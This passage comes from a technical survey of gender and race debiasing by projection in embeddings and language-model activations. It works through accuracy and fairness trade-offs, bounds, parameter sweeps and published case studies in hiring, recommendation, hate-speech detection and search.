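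Amin and colleagues tested this on job biographies. They subtracted one gender's average embedding from the other's to get a single vector, whose correlation with gender was above 0.95. They also analysed differences in covariance and found additional but weaker bias directions. Neutralising the main direction changed the outcomes for each group but barely affected overall accuracy.

The bound is reassuring only if it is small compared with the usual distance between a score and the cut-off. If many people score close to the cut-off, even a small shift can change many decisions. The change in the gap between the groups' average scores also contains the factor w·b, so a fixed classifier that ignores b loses no accuracy from the edit but doesn't become fairer either.

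### An example with two features

A classifier has to separate suitable from unsuitable applicants, who are equally common, using two features, the component along b and a component at right angles to it. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The class averages are 2 apart along b and 1 apart along the other feature, with their midpoint at zero.

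The best linear classifier weights each feature by how far apart the classes are, so w = (2, 1). The classes' average scores are 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 apart, and the standard deviation of the scores within each class is √(2² + 1²) = √5. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, accuracy is

Φ(5/(2√5)) = Φ(1.118) = 86.8%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Removal multiplies the first feature by k = 1 − θ, so the fixed classifier's accuracy becomes

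Φ((4k + 1)/(2√(4k² + 1))).

Suppose that women and men within each class differ by a small amount along b. The resulting gap in scores matters relative to the spread of scores within a class, so the table gives the ratio of gap to spread as a share of its original value. The last two columns swap the separations, so the classes are 1 apart along b and 2 apart along the other feature.

| θ | Accuracy, classes 2 apart along b | Group gap left | Accuracy, classes 1 apart along b | Group gap left |
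|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 100% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 79% | 86.2% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 79.8% | 42% | 85.2% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 75.4% | 22% | 84.7% | 11% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0% | 84.1% | 0% |

When the task relies on b, removing half of the component lowers accuracy by 1.2 points but narrows the relative gap by only 21%. The gap in raw scores halves, but the spread of the scores also falls, from 2.24 to 1.41, because much of it came from b. Removing the other half lowers accuracy by another 16.5 points. When the task relies mostly on the other feature, full removal lowers accuracy by less than 3 points, so there is little reason to stop halfway.

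The share of dimensions removed is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular task will lose. Both versions of the example lose one dimension out of two, but accuracy falls by 17.7 points in one and 2.7 in the other. Dev and Phillips expected that losing one of 300 dimensions would matter little, which is reasonable for word vectors in general.

These figures assume the classifier is not retrained. Retraining it without regularisation would restore both the 86.8% accuracy and the original group gap at any θ below 1, because partial removal is invertible. At θ = 1, retraining doesn't help because only the second feature is left.

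### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Sometimes the protected attribute itself helps to predict the outcome, so removing it can reduce accuracy however well b is estimated. For example, if a disease is much more common in one group, a model without information about group membership will make more diagnostic mistakes unless other features make up for it.

In other cases the attribute is irrelevant to the task, but the estimated direction overlaps with features that are relevant. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* warns that orthogonal projection may remove task-relevant components when they are partly entangled with the bias. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes existing removal methods as "overzealous" because they also remove part of the features the model should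 use.

Suppose the true gender direction is (1, 0), which carries no information about the task, and the classes are 2 apart along (0, 1). Removing the true direction leaves accuracy at 84.1%. If the estimated direction is instead (0.809, 0.588), removing it leaves only the direction (−0.588, 0.809), along which the classes are 1.62 apart, and accuracy falls to 79.1%. Some of the gender difference also remains. This estimate has the same cosine with the true direction as Dev and Phillips found between their two gender directions. The example is close to a worst case because the whole error points towards the task direction. In 300 dimensions, most of a random error would point elsewhere.

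Such errors can do more damage when many directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) discusses evidence that iterative nullspace projection also makes random changes to the embeddings, so it is difficult to tell whether a drop in performance comes from the loss of the attribute.

The remaining possible cause is that the embedding still holds what the task needs, but the downstream model was fitted to the old vectors. Suppose the class averages along b in the first version of the two-feature example are 0 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. The original classifier then needs a cut-off of 2. Full removal lowers most people's scores, so accuracy falls to 53.0% if the cut-off stays at 2. Moving the cut-off to zero raises accuracy to 69.1%. Subtracting θ((x − μ)·b)b, where μ is the average embedding,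 avoids the problem.

Refitting the whole classifier can recover more of the lost accuracy, because the remaining features often duplicate some of the removed information. Refitting can also undo much of the gain in fairness, as it did in the LEACE test on biographies.

Comparing versions of a system helps to tell these causes apart. If a new cut-off or a refitted classifier restores the accuracy, the old weights caused the loss. If accuracy improves when b comes from comparisons within each occupation (female nurses with male nurses, female surgeons with male surgeons), the original direction probably contained occupational content. But the proof by He and colleagues implies that removing the within-occupation direction can leave the overall group averages unequal.

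### Groups with different base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that a model predicts. When base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates) must lose some accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on this loss in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates and s the common selection rate. If 31% of a group qualifies and the model selects 20%, it must be wrong about at least 11% of the group. In general, the error rate in each group is at least the distance between its base rate and s, so

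error₀ + error₁ ≥ |π₀ − s| + |π₁ − s| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

This holds for every method, including full projection, if the final predictions satisfy demographic parity. In the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. The error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one of them must be 9.85% or more. A model could predict high earnings for 31.0% of each group and make no errors on men, but it would then be wrong about at least 19.7% of women. Since women are 32.7% of the dataset, the overall error could still be as low as 6.4%.

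If the selection rates may differ by Δ, the lower bound falls to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ. Zhao and Gordon compared an ordinary neural network with versions they penalised for making gender easy to predict from the network's internal representation. The last column below is 0.197 minus each measured gap.

| Strength of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in selection rates | Lower bound on the sum |
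|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points while overall error rose by only 0.9 points. The bound rose much faster than the actual error because the original network already made many mistakes, and an imperfect model can get closer to equal selection rates partly by changing which people it misclassifies. The strongest penalty then added 3.5 points of error and hardly narrowed the gap. These networks learned their representations through adversarial training, so the numbers don't apply to projection, but the same comparison with the bound would work there.

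The bound applies only to demographic parity. A perfect model of the Adult data would select 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, which violates demographic parity, but its true-positive rate would be 100% for both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect predictor can also satisfy accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, even when base rates differ. The bound therefore doesn't show that giving qualified women and men the same chance of selection must reduce accuracy.

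Demographic parity doesn't ensure accuracy parity. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the groups' selection rates became much closer, but the difference between their error rates barely changed, from 0.115 without the penalty to 0.112 with the strongest one.

### Accuracy measured on biased labels

All of this assumes the labels are correct. In hiring, the label is often a past decision. If past decisions were unfair, a model that reproduces them looks more accurate than one that doesn't.

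Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for a job, and 300 people in each group were qualified. Past managers hired all 300 qualified men but only 150 of the qualified women. If their decisions are used as the labels, a model that copies them scores 100%. A model that selects all 600 qualified people scores 92.5%, because its decisions differ from the labels for the 150 women whom the managers wrongly turned down. Debiasing therefore appears to lower accuracy by 7.5 points, although accuracy measured against true qualifications rises from 92.5% to 100%.

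The base-rate bound has the same weakness. According to the labels, 30% of men and 15% of women are suitable, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.15. The fair model meets this minimum, with an error rate of zero for men and 0.15 for women, but the labels are wrong in every case counted as an error.

Checking for this requires a better measure of quality than the decisions themselves. Petkova and colleagues, in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, use résumés with both unbiased and gender-biased scores, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did. A model can then be trained on the biased scores and tested against the unbiased ones. Employers might use later job performance, but they have it only for the people they hired.

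Without such data, the way decisions changed gives some indication of why accuracy fell. If most of the new "errors" are women whom the managers rejected and the model now selects, biased labels are a plausible explanation. If the edited model also starts to reject successful employees of both sexes, it has probably lost useful information, and the whole drop in accuracy shouldn't be attributed to biased labels.

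### Keeping the covariance with the task label

When accurate task labels are available, an edit can try to protect the information that predicts them. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters do this with SPLINCE, which the first version of their paper called SPLICE. The method makes the protected attribute linearly unpredictable while preserving the covariance between the embedding and the task label.

Let g_z be the covariance of the embedding with the protected attribute and g_y its covariance with the task label. Each is a vector with one number per coordinate. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P, applied to the centred embeddings, that satisfies

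P g_z = 0 and P g_y = g_y.

The condition on g_z is the one LEACE uses, and it is equivalent to equal group averages. The condition on g_y is new. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the length of g_y would in general be a weaker requirement. The vector could then change direction, and a fixed classifier would no longer be aligned with the task signal.

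Many matrices satisfy both conditions, and SPLINCE is the one that changes the embeddings least on average. With two groups and two task labels, the result can be written in the notation used so far:

x' = x − (a·(x − μ))b, with a·b = 1 and a·t = 0.

Here b points along the difference between the group averages, and t along the difference between the averages of the two task classes. The subtraction is along b, and a determines its size. Because a is perpendicular to t, the subtraction leaves the difference between the class averages unchanged. Among all vectors a that meet the two conditions, SPLINCE uses the one for which a·x varies least. LEACE does the same without requiring a·t = 0. Both are oblique projections because a and b generally point in different directions.

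In this example, groups A and B are the same size, and 70% of people in A and 30% in B are qualified. The first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the second is 1 for qualified people and −1 for everyone else. The average embedding is (1, 0.4) for A and (−1, −0.4) for B, so b points along (1, 0.4). The average is (0.4, 1) for qualified people and (−0.4, −1) for unqualified people, so t points along (0.4, 1). The table shows the second coordinate, which a classifier trained on the original embeddings would use.

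| Second coordinate | Original | Ordinary projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Qualified, group B | 1 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Unqualified, group A | −1 | −1.21 | −1.40 | −1.67 |
| Unqualified, group B | −1 | −0.52 | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| Average of qualified minus average of unqualified | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

All three edits make the group averages equal, and only SPLINCE keeps the full difference between qualified and unqualified people. But the edited columns are multiples of one another, so the larger difference under SPLINCE doesn't make qualified people any easier to tell apart from unqualified people.

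This is an instance of the same paper's theorem on projections that remove the same subspace. After unregularised retraining, SPLINCE, LEACE and ordinary projection along the mean difference give identical predictions. SPLINCE can do better when a model's later layers stay fixed and depend on a signal of the original size, or when regularisation would limit a retrained model's use of a weaker signal.

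Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLINCE outperformed the baselines on two datasets, removing the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task. The datasets were Bias in Bios, the biographies used in earlier experiments, and WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether a system links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Given the theorem, any advantage over LEACE must come from how the tests used the edited embeddings, since the two methods leave the same linear information behind.

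Bias in Bios may also be an easy test, because a method may do well on it by handling little more than pronouns and honorifics. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that deleting these words from the biographies is enough to make a classifier trained on them unbiased. However, that result came from a linear probe on a small language model, and in the experiment by Prost and colleagues, deleting gendered words closed only part of the true-positive-rate gap.

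### When the preserved covariance brings group differences back

SPLINCE equalises the groups' overall averages, but it creates a difference among qualified people, as the table shows. Qualified people in both groups scored 1 before the edit. Now those in group B score 1.67 and those in group A score 0.71. If an employer accepts the highest-scoring 15% of all applicants, every qualified person in group B gets a place and nobody in group A does.

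Ordinary projection and LEACE produce the same ranking. Group A has more qualified members, so its average can equal group B's only if its members score lower than members of group B with the same qualifications. He and colleagues proved this conflict, and an edit that preserves the task signal cannot avoid it by erasing that signal. The gap between qualified members of the two groups is 0.80 with LEACE and 0.95 with SPLINCE, which matters to a fixed model that adds this coordinate to others. If the base rates were equal, b and t would be orthogonal in this example, and all three edits would remove the first coordinate and leave the second alone.

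The labels partly determine whether the new difference is unfair. If "qualified" means "hired in the past" and managers held group B to a higher standard, the hired members of group B may be stronger candidates and deserve some of their advantage.

Biased labels cause another problem, because SPLINCE preserves the embeddings' covariance with the labels even when those labels record biased decisions. Suppose managers preferred applicants who described themselves in a stereotypically masculine way. An edit can equalise the average scores of women and men while still favouring the women and men who write that way. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023) describes research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on this effect, which they call social norm bias. They tested three common fairness techniques on 397,340 biographies and found that the bias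 can remain after the adjustment. They did not test SPLINCE, but its two conditions do not rule out the effect.

The method also becomes unstable when the attribute and the label nearly coincide. The conditions a·b = 1 and a·t = 0 cannot both hold if b and t are parallel. If the angle between them is φ, the vector a must be at least 1/sin φ long. This minimum is 1.4 in the example, but it rises to 9.5 with base rates of 95% and 5% instead of 70% and 30%, so the edit could magnify a small random difference between two people almost tenfold. Preserving the covariance then keeps the class averages apart but adds so much noise that a fixed classifier may still lose most of its accuracy.

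## Choosing the strength from measured trade-offs

How much a given θ reduces accuracy depends on the downstream model, so the practical way to choose θ is to try several values in the system that will use the embeddings. This requires three separate datasets: a training set to estimate b and fit the downstream model, a development set to compare values of θ, and a test set held back until the choice is final.

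### Deciding what to measure

Whoever runs the comparison should write down the task metric, the measure of the group gap and the rule for choosing between settings before the first run. Otherwise they can easily pick whichever measure favors the setting they prefer.

Reducing the gap to a single figure involves several choices. A classifier with 28 occupations and two genders has 28 true-positive-rate gaps, one per occupation. Prost and colleagues average them, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues take the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one setting has a gap of 0.06 in each of three occupations, and another has gaps of 0, 0 and 0.15. The second setting is better by the average (0.05 against 0.06) but worse by the root mean square (0.087 against 0.060).

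Han, Baldwin and Cohn provide a checklist for reporting such measures in *Fair Enough* (2023). It covers the number of people in each combination of group and class, the metric, whether the comparison uses raw scores, gaps or ratios, and how the final figure combines groups and classes. They recommend raw scores if the main concern is how well the system serves the worst-off group, because a gap doesn't show the level of performance.

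### Running the sweep

1. Estimate b on the training set and keep it fixed.
2. Edit the embeddings with θ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then with 0.95, 0.99 and 1.
3. Run the frozen model, trained on the original embeddings, on each edited version of the development set.
4. For each θ, train a new model on the edited training set, with several random seeds, and run it on the development set.
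5. Record the accuracy, the group gap and each group's own results for both models.

The extra θ values near 1 are included because the refitted model can compensate for partial removal and may hardly change until θ is close to 1. If the organisation will retrain its model on the edited embeddings, only the refitted results matter, because the frozen results apply to a model that is not retrained.

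The refitted model also needs a fixed tuning policy. Searching for the best training settings separately at each θ may result in a weaker penalty on large weights, which makes it easier for the model to recover the bias component. Prost and colleagues tuned their network on the original GloVe vectors and used the same settings for every edited version. This keeps the comparison simple, but it may favour the original vectors.

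The measurements should come from the whole system, because measuring the embedding model alone can be misleading. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that an embedding model has retrieved. It multiplies each query's component along a bias direction by a constant, which corresponds to 1 − θ, and increases the constant to add bias. For gender, the bias of the answers closely followed the bias of the embedding model. For political leaning, this happened only with the two larger Llama models, while the bias of the other models' answers levelled off around zero.

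### How much of the difference is noise

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) plots performance and fairness against the strength of debiasing, with a shaded band for the 95% confidence interval. Such bands are often wider than people expect. If a model selects a share p of the qualified people in each of two groups of size n, the standard error of the gap is

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

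With p = 0.8 and 400 qualified people per group, the standard error is 0.028, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 percentage points on either side of the measured gap. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 12,300 qualified people per group.

Comparing two values of θ takes fewer people because both settings run on the same development set, so much of the noise cancels. A paired bootstrap resamples people from that set with replacement, computes the gap under both settings for each resample, and measures the spread of the differences. It doesn't cover variation between training runs, which is why step 4 uses several seeds.

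### Discarding and choosing

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and the gap, and better on at least one. *FAIR* (2020), which studies a different debiasing method, calls dominated models "obviously irrelevant". The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto front, where a smaller gap always comes with lower accuracy.

Suppose a sweep produces these results:

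| θ | Accuracy | True-positive rate, men | True-positive rate, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 81.1% | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 80.6% | 81% | 73% | 8 points |
| 0.9 | 80.3% | 81% | 76% | 5 points |
| 1 | 78.9% | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The setting θ = 0.8 can be ruled out because θ = 0.7 is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The other five settings are all on the Pareto front, and the choice between them depends on the selection rule. If accuracy may fall by at most two points, θ = 0.9 gives the smallest gap. Minimising the gap with no limit on accuracy loss gives θ = 1.

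Full removal (θ = 1) narrows the gap to two points only by lowering men's true-positive rate from 85% to 75%, while women's stays at 73%. At θ = 0.9, women gain three points and men lose four. A second limit, such as a maximum loss of five points for any group, rules out settings like θ = 1.

Another common rule minimises the distance to an ideal model with perfect accuracy and no gap:

√((1 − accuracy)² + gap²)

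In the example, this formula selects θ = 0.7, whose distance of 0.202 is slightly smaller than the 0.203 for θ = 0.9. A stated limit is easier to explain and defend than the formula, which gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of the gap. Few organisations would choose that weighting deliberately.

The rule for selecting a model can also change which method seems best. Han and colleagues compared iterative nullspace projection (INLP) with three adversarial methods on biographies labelled by gender and economic status. They selected a model for each method under seven rules and scored each selected model by its distance from perfect accuracy and fairness, multiplied by 100. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule. INLP scored 41.9 when the rule was to maximise accuracy and 70.2 when it was to maximise fairness. If fairness was perfect in the second case,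 accuracy was about 30%, so the rule, which set no minimum accuracy, had selected a nearly useless classifier. To compare whole methods, Han and colleagues prefer the area under the trade-off curve, which doesn't require selecting a model.

The last step is to run the chosen setting once on the test set. Its development results are too optimistic because the best-scoring setting usually wins partly by chance. If eleven settings had the same true gap and independent errors of 0.028, the smallest measured gap would be about 4.5 points below the true one on average. The errors in a real sweep are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but measuring the real improvement still requires fresh data.

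### A separate weight for each category

Sugino and Itoh ran a sweep on Japanese word vectors, with a separate θ for each subject area. They used word2vec vectors that Tohoku University trained on Japanese Wikipedia, and kept only nouns written in Japanese script. To find b, they translated an English list of gendered word pairs and dropped those that lose their gender in Japanese, such as the word for "postwoman". They did not edit the gendered words.

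They first tried to group the vectors by k-means clustering, but no number of clusters was clearly best. They then trained a BERT-based classifier to sort words into entertainment, science, politics, sports and business. They trained it on headlines from a news collection and on word lists that they had generated with GPT-4o and checked.

For each edited vector, a search program finds the most similar vector in the original embedding, and the classifier assigns that vector's word to a category. The test counts the result as correct if it matches the category from before debiasing.

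| Edit | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Full removal in every category | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| A separate θ for each category | 0.933 | 0.933 |

Full removal reduced accuracy in every category, most of all in politics and science. Political words tended to move to entertainment, and scientific words to politics or entertainment. Entertainment and sports words mostly stayed where they were. Sugino and Itoh suggest that entertainment is stable because it contains the most words, but business has the fewest and still did better than politics and science.

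They then varied θ for politics from 0 to 1 while keeping it at 1 for the other four categories. As a measure of bias, they took strongly gendered political words and compared their similarity to a word for men with their similarity to a word for women. Accuracy was almost flat between θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.7. The Pareto front consisted of 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so the values from 0.1 to 0.5 were dominated. Giving accuracy and bias equal weight led to θ = 0.7. They repeated the search for the other categories:

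| Category | θ to protect accuracy | θ for equal weight | θ to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0 or 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8–1 |
| Science | 0.5–0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9–1 |
| Business | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8–1 |
| Sports | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Entertainment | 0.7–0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The settings in the middle column gave an accuracy of 0.933, which recovers 83% of the loss from full removal. The trade-off is that political and business words keep 30% of their gender component and entertainment words keep 10%.

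The test's main weakness is that its answer key is the model's own predictions before debiasing. It therefore measures how little the predictions change, and those predictions may have been wrong to begin with. If gender had caused the model to put a political word under entertainment, correcting this would count as an error. Taken literally, this scoring should give the unedited vectors 100%, and Sugino and Itoh don't explain why those vectors score 94.9%.

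The test is also insensitive to small edits. As long as an edited vector is still closest to its own original, the classifier receives the same word and gives the same answer. This may be why accuracy stays flat up to θ = 0.7, and the flat accuracy is weak evidence of how the edits would affect a downstream model that uses the vectors directly.

Sugino and Itoh compare their five weights only with full removal, so a single θ of 0.8 for all words might have done equally well. They also report no confidence intervals and no test of the chosen weights on new words. The experiment is a useful demonstration of the search, but it doesn't justify using its values of θ in another system.

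### Occupation classification

The experiment by Prost and colleagues, described earlier, shows why a sweep should include the unedited embeddings. Their six versions of the input can be compared in the same way as values of θ:

| Input | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | – |
| Hard debiasing, gendered words spared | 0.807 | 0.119 | Original GloVe |
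| Projection of every word, no equalising | 0.815 | 0.103 | Original GloVe |
| Equalising only | 0.817 | 0.080 | Projection and equalising |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.804 | 0.070 | Projection and equalising |
| Projection of every word and equalising | 0.817 | 0.069 | – |

The original vectors dominate two of the edited versions. Only the original vectors and one edited version are on the Pareto front, and the edited version loses so little accuracy that it would be the choice under almost any reasonable limit on that loss.

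The measurements fit the earlier explanation that neutral words obscure the gender signal from words like "she". The average gender component was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, where negative means male, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. For the neutral words alone, the averages were closer, at −0.159 and −0.148.

Projection alone can work better when b comes from the biographies themselves. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* edits one vector per biography, along the difference between the average vectors of women and men. With FastText vectors, this single projection was better than INLP on both measures, with accuracy of 75.6% against 73.6% and a gap of 0.092 against 0.103. With BERT, it was slightly more accurate than INLP (75.2% against 74.7%) but had a larger gap (0.083 against 0.065). Editing the biography's vector probably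 helps because it removes the average gender difference directly from the classifier's input.

### Career and college recommendations

Islam and colleagues tested projection in a neural network that recommends careers or college majors. The network first learns user embeddings from plentiful data, such as film ratings or Facebook likes, and then learns to recommend careers or majors, for which there is only one example per user. The full method, neural fair collaborative filtering (NFCF), projects the user embeddings between these two stages and adds a penalty for unequal recommendations in the second.

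The embedding-only variant has no penalty. It trains both stages on the original embeddings, then removes the bias component from new users' embeddings. It therefore tests full projection with a frozen downstream model.

Islam and colleagues measured bias with ε. For each item, they took the logarithm of the ratio between women's and men's average scores, or of the ratio for not recommending the item if that was larger, and then averaged the results over all items. An ε of 0 means equal treatment, and 0.188 corresponds to a typical ratio of 1.21. The hit rate is the share of test users whose actual career was among the top five suggestions, or whose actual major was among the top ten.

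| Method | Careers, hit rate | Careers, ε | Majors, hit rate | Majors, ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.376 |
| Embedding-only variant | 0.661 | 0.091 | 0.557 | 0.359 |
| Projection before the second stage, no penalty | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.557 | 0.363 |
| Full NFCF | 0.670 | 0.083 | 0.551 | 0.302 |
| Earlier method, projection and logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.229 | 0.419 | 0.407 |

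Projection alone halved ε for careers with almost no loss in performance, but it lowered ε by less than 5% for majors, where most of the improvement came from the penalty. One likely reason is that the data on majors are skewed. Women were 27% of the computer science students in the Facebook data, and a network can learn such patterns from whatever gender information remains after projection.

The second and third rows directly compare a frozen model with a refitted one, which is rare, and the results are nearly the same. Refitting therefore did not undo the benefit here, although it largely did in the LEACE test on biographies. However, that test measured gaps within professions, while ε compares all women with all men, which is much closer to what projection along the average difference equalises.

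The method in the last row uses the same kind of projection but makes the final recommendations with a simpler model. It is less accurate than the unedited neural network and has a higher ε on both datasets, so the choice of downstream model mattered more than the edit.

Islam and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by choosing the fairest result on a development set from those that lost at most 2% of accuracy. The embedding-only variant had nothing to tune because it always removed the whole component. The career data have only about 1,480 test users, so the difference between hit rates of 0.667 and 0.661 amounts to nine people.

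### Hate-speech detection

In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Sun, Kim and colleagues compared hard debiasing with soft debiasing at λ = 0.2, the value Manzini and colleagues had used. They edited word2vec, FastText and GloVe vectors, kept them fixed, and trained a new neural network on each version.

They tested for two kinds of unfairness. They used 83,077 tweets with information about the authors to check whether a detector wrongly flagged harmless posts by women or non-white authors, and 44,671 posts with information about the targets to check whether it missed hate speech aimed at particular groups.

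Neither method had a reliable benefit. In the test on targets, only two of the 18 changes in the gap between groups were statistically significant, and both were for the worse. With the original word2vec vectors, the odds that the detector would miss an offensive post were about a third lower for posts targeting women than for posts targeting men, but after either kind of debiasing they were about 30% higher. These two results are uncertain, because their p-values were 0.041 and 0.042, and about one in 20 such tests comes out significant by chance.

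The results for authors are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced false alarms for women relative to men, but in their table it did so for only one of the three embeddings, and the reduction was very small. They conclude that embedding debiasing doesn't effectively reduce bias against authors and has limited success for targets.

F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts also changed little, by at most 0.023 in either direction, and FastText's scores mostly improved.

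The experiment tests only one value of λ, so it can't show whether a softer edit is better. That value was not especially mild either. Soft debiasing raised the average cosine distance between gendered and neutral words in the word2vec vectors from 0.813 to 0.896, while hard debiasing raised it only to 0.823. Testing a range of λ values would show whether any of them improves the detector.

### Search rankings

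*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) studied whether search engines answer queries about stereotypically female topics with documents full of stereotypically female language, and likewise for stereotypically male topics and language. The study used 249 queries and about 528,000 news articles. Its measure, GSR, scores each query and document by the average gender component of its words, then takes the slope of the line relating document scores to query scores.

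A perfect engine that returned exactly the relevant articles would have a GSR slope of 0.085 rather than zero, because relevant articles naturally share vocabulary with the query. Fabris and colleagues therefore express each engine's GSR as the excess over 0.085.

| Ranking method | Excess, original vectors | Excess, hard debiasing | Mean average precision, original | Mean average precision, hard debiasing |
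|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word2vec vectors | 84% | 62% | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Average weighted by how informative words are | 77% | 55% | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Average of FastText vectors | 46% | 35% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Neural ranker MatchPyramid | 6% | 6% | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Neural ranker DRMM | 28% | 25% | 0.260 | 0.259 |

Fabris and colleagues report a reduction of 10–25% for the first three methods. These seem to be percentage points in the excess columns, such as the fall from 84% to 62%. The reduction is 24–29% of the excess, but only 7–12% of the whole GSR. Most of the stereotyping remains by any of these measures. Editing every word instead of only the neutral ones made almost no further difference.

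Retrieval quality hardly changed on average, but most queries have little gender content, so their results stay the same and dominate the average. For the ranker that averages word2vec vectors, more gendered queries tended to have their results reordered more (correlation 0.81). A useful test would report precision separately for the most gendered queries, just as a hiring test reports accuracy for each group.

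Replacing the ranker helped far more than editing the vectors. DRMM with unedited vectors had almost four times the precision of the edited word2vec average and less than half its excess stereotyping. Standard keyword methods such as BM25 also had only 4–11% excess stereotyping. A sweep over θ can find the best setting for one system, but comparing that system with a different one is also worthwhile.

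### Language models that screen candidates

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related edit inside language models asked to decide whether to interview a candidate. They edited the activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each position in the text, along one direction for race and one for gender. The edit removes all variation along each direction by setting the component to the midpoint between the two group averages instead of to zero.

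In a simple test with instructions against bias, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gaps rose to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Debiasing would have looked unnecessary on the simple test, which is a good reason to run the sweep on realistic inputs.

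The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from a separate synthetic dataset with explicit signals such as names.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. With a limit of one point, it would be acceptable only for the first two models. Ordinary full projection, which sets the component to zero, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks didn't test partial removal, so it is unknown whether a weaker edit would keep the Gemma-3 models within the limit.

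### Scrubbing and adversarial training in recruitment

The recruitment study by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys follows the selection procedure more closely than any of the projection experiments, but it compares scrubbing the biographies with adversarial training instead of testing projection. Adversarial training adds a second output that predicts gender and adjusts the network's shared layers to make that prediction harder.

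For each method, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models with different weights on fairness and kept those on the Pareto front. They then discarded any whose validation error was more than 30% (for original biographies) or 10% (for scrubbed ones) above that of the model chosen for accuracy alone. From the rest, they took the model with the most similar score distributions for men and women, retrained it and tested it once on held-out data. The generous limits make sense because the error is measured against gender-biased scores, and a fairer model's predictions should differ from some of them.

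The table shows averages over the nine embedding models. Recall is the share of the truly best 100 candidates who appear in the model's top 100.

| Method | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap | Women-to-men ratio in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 93.4% | 39.7% | 53.8 points | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training | 91.4% | 60.8% | 30.6 points | 0.55 |
| Scrubbing | 81.6% | 66.0% | 15.6 points | 0.75 |
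| Scrubbing and adversarial training | 87.8% | 69.1% | 18.7 points | 0.76 |

Scrubbing narrowed the gap much more than adversarial training, but about 12 points of the improvement came from lower recall for men. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the list has only 100 places and more of them now go to women. Combining the two methods found more of the best candidates among both men and women than scrubbing alone did, but the gap grew by three points because recall rose more for men. Someone who looked only at the gap would therefore reject the combination.

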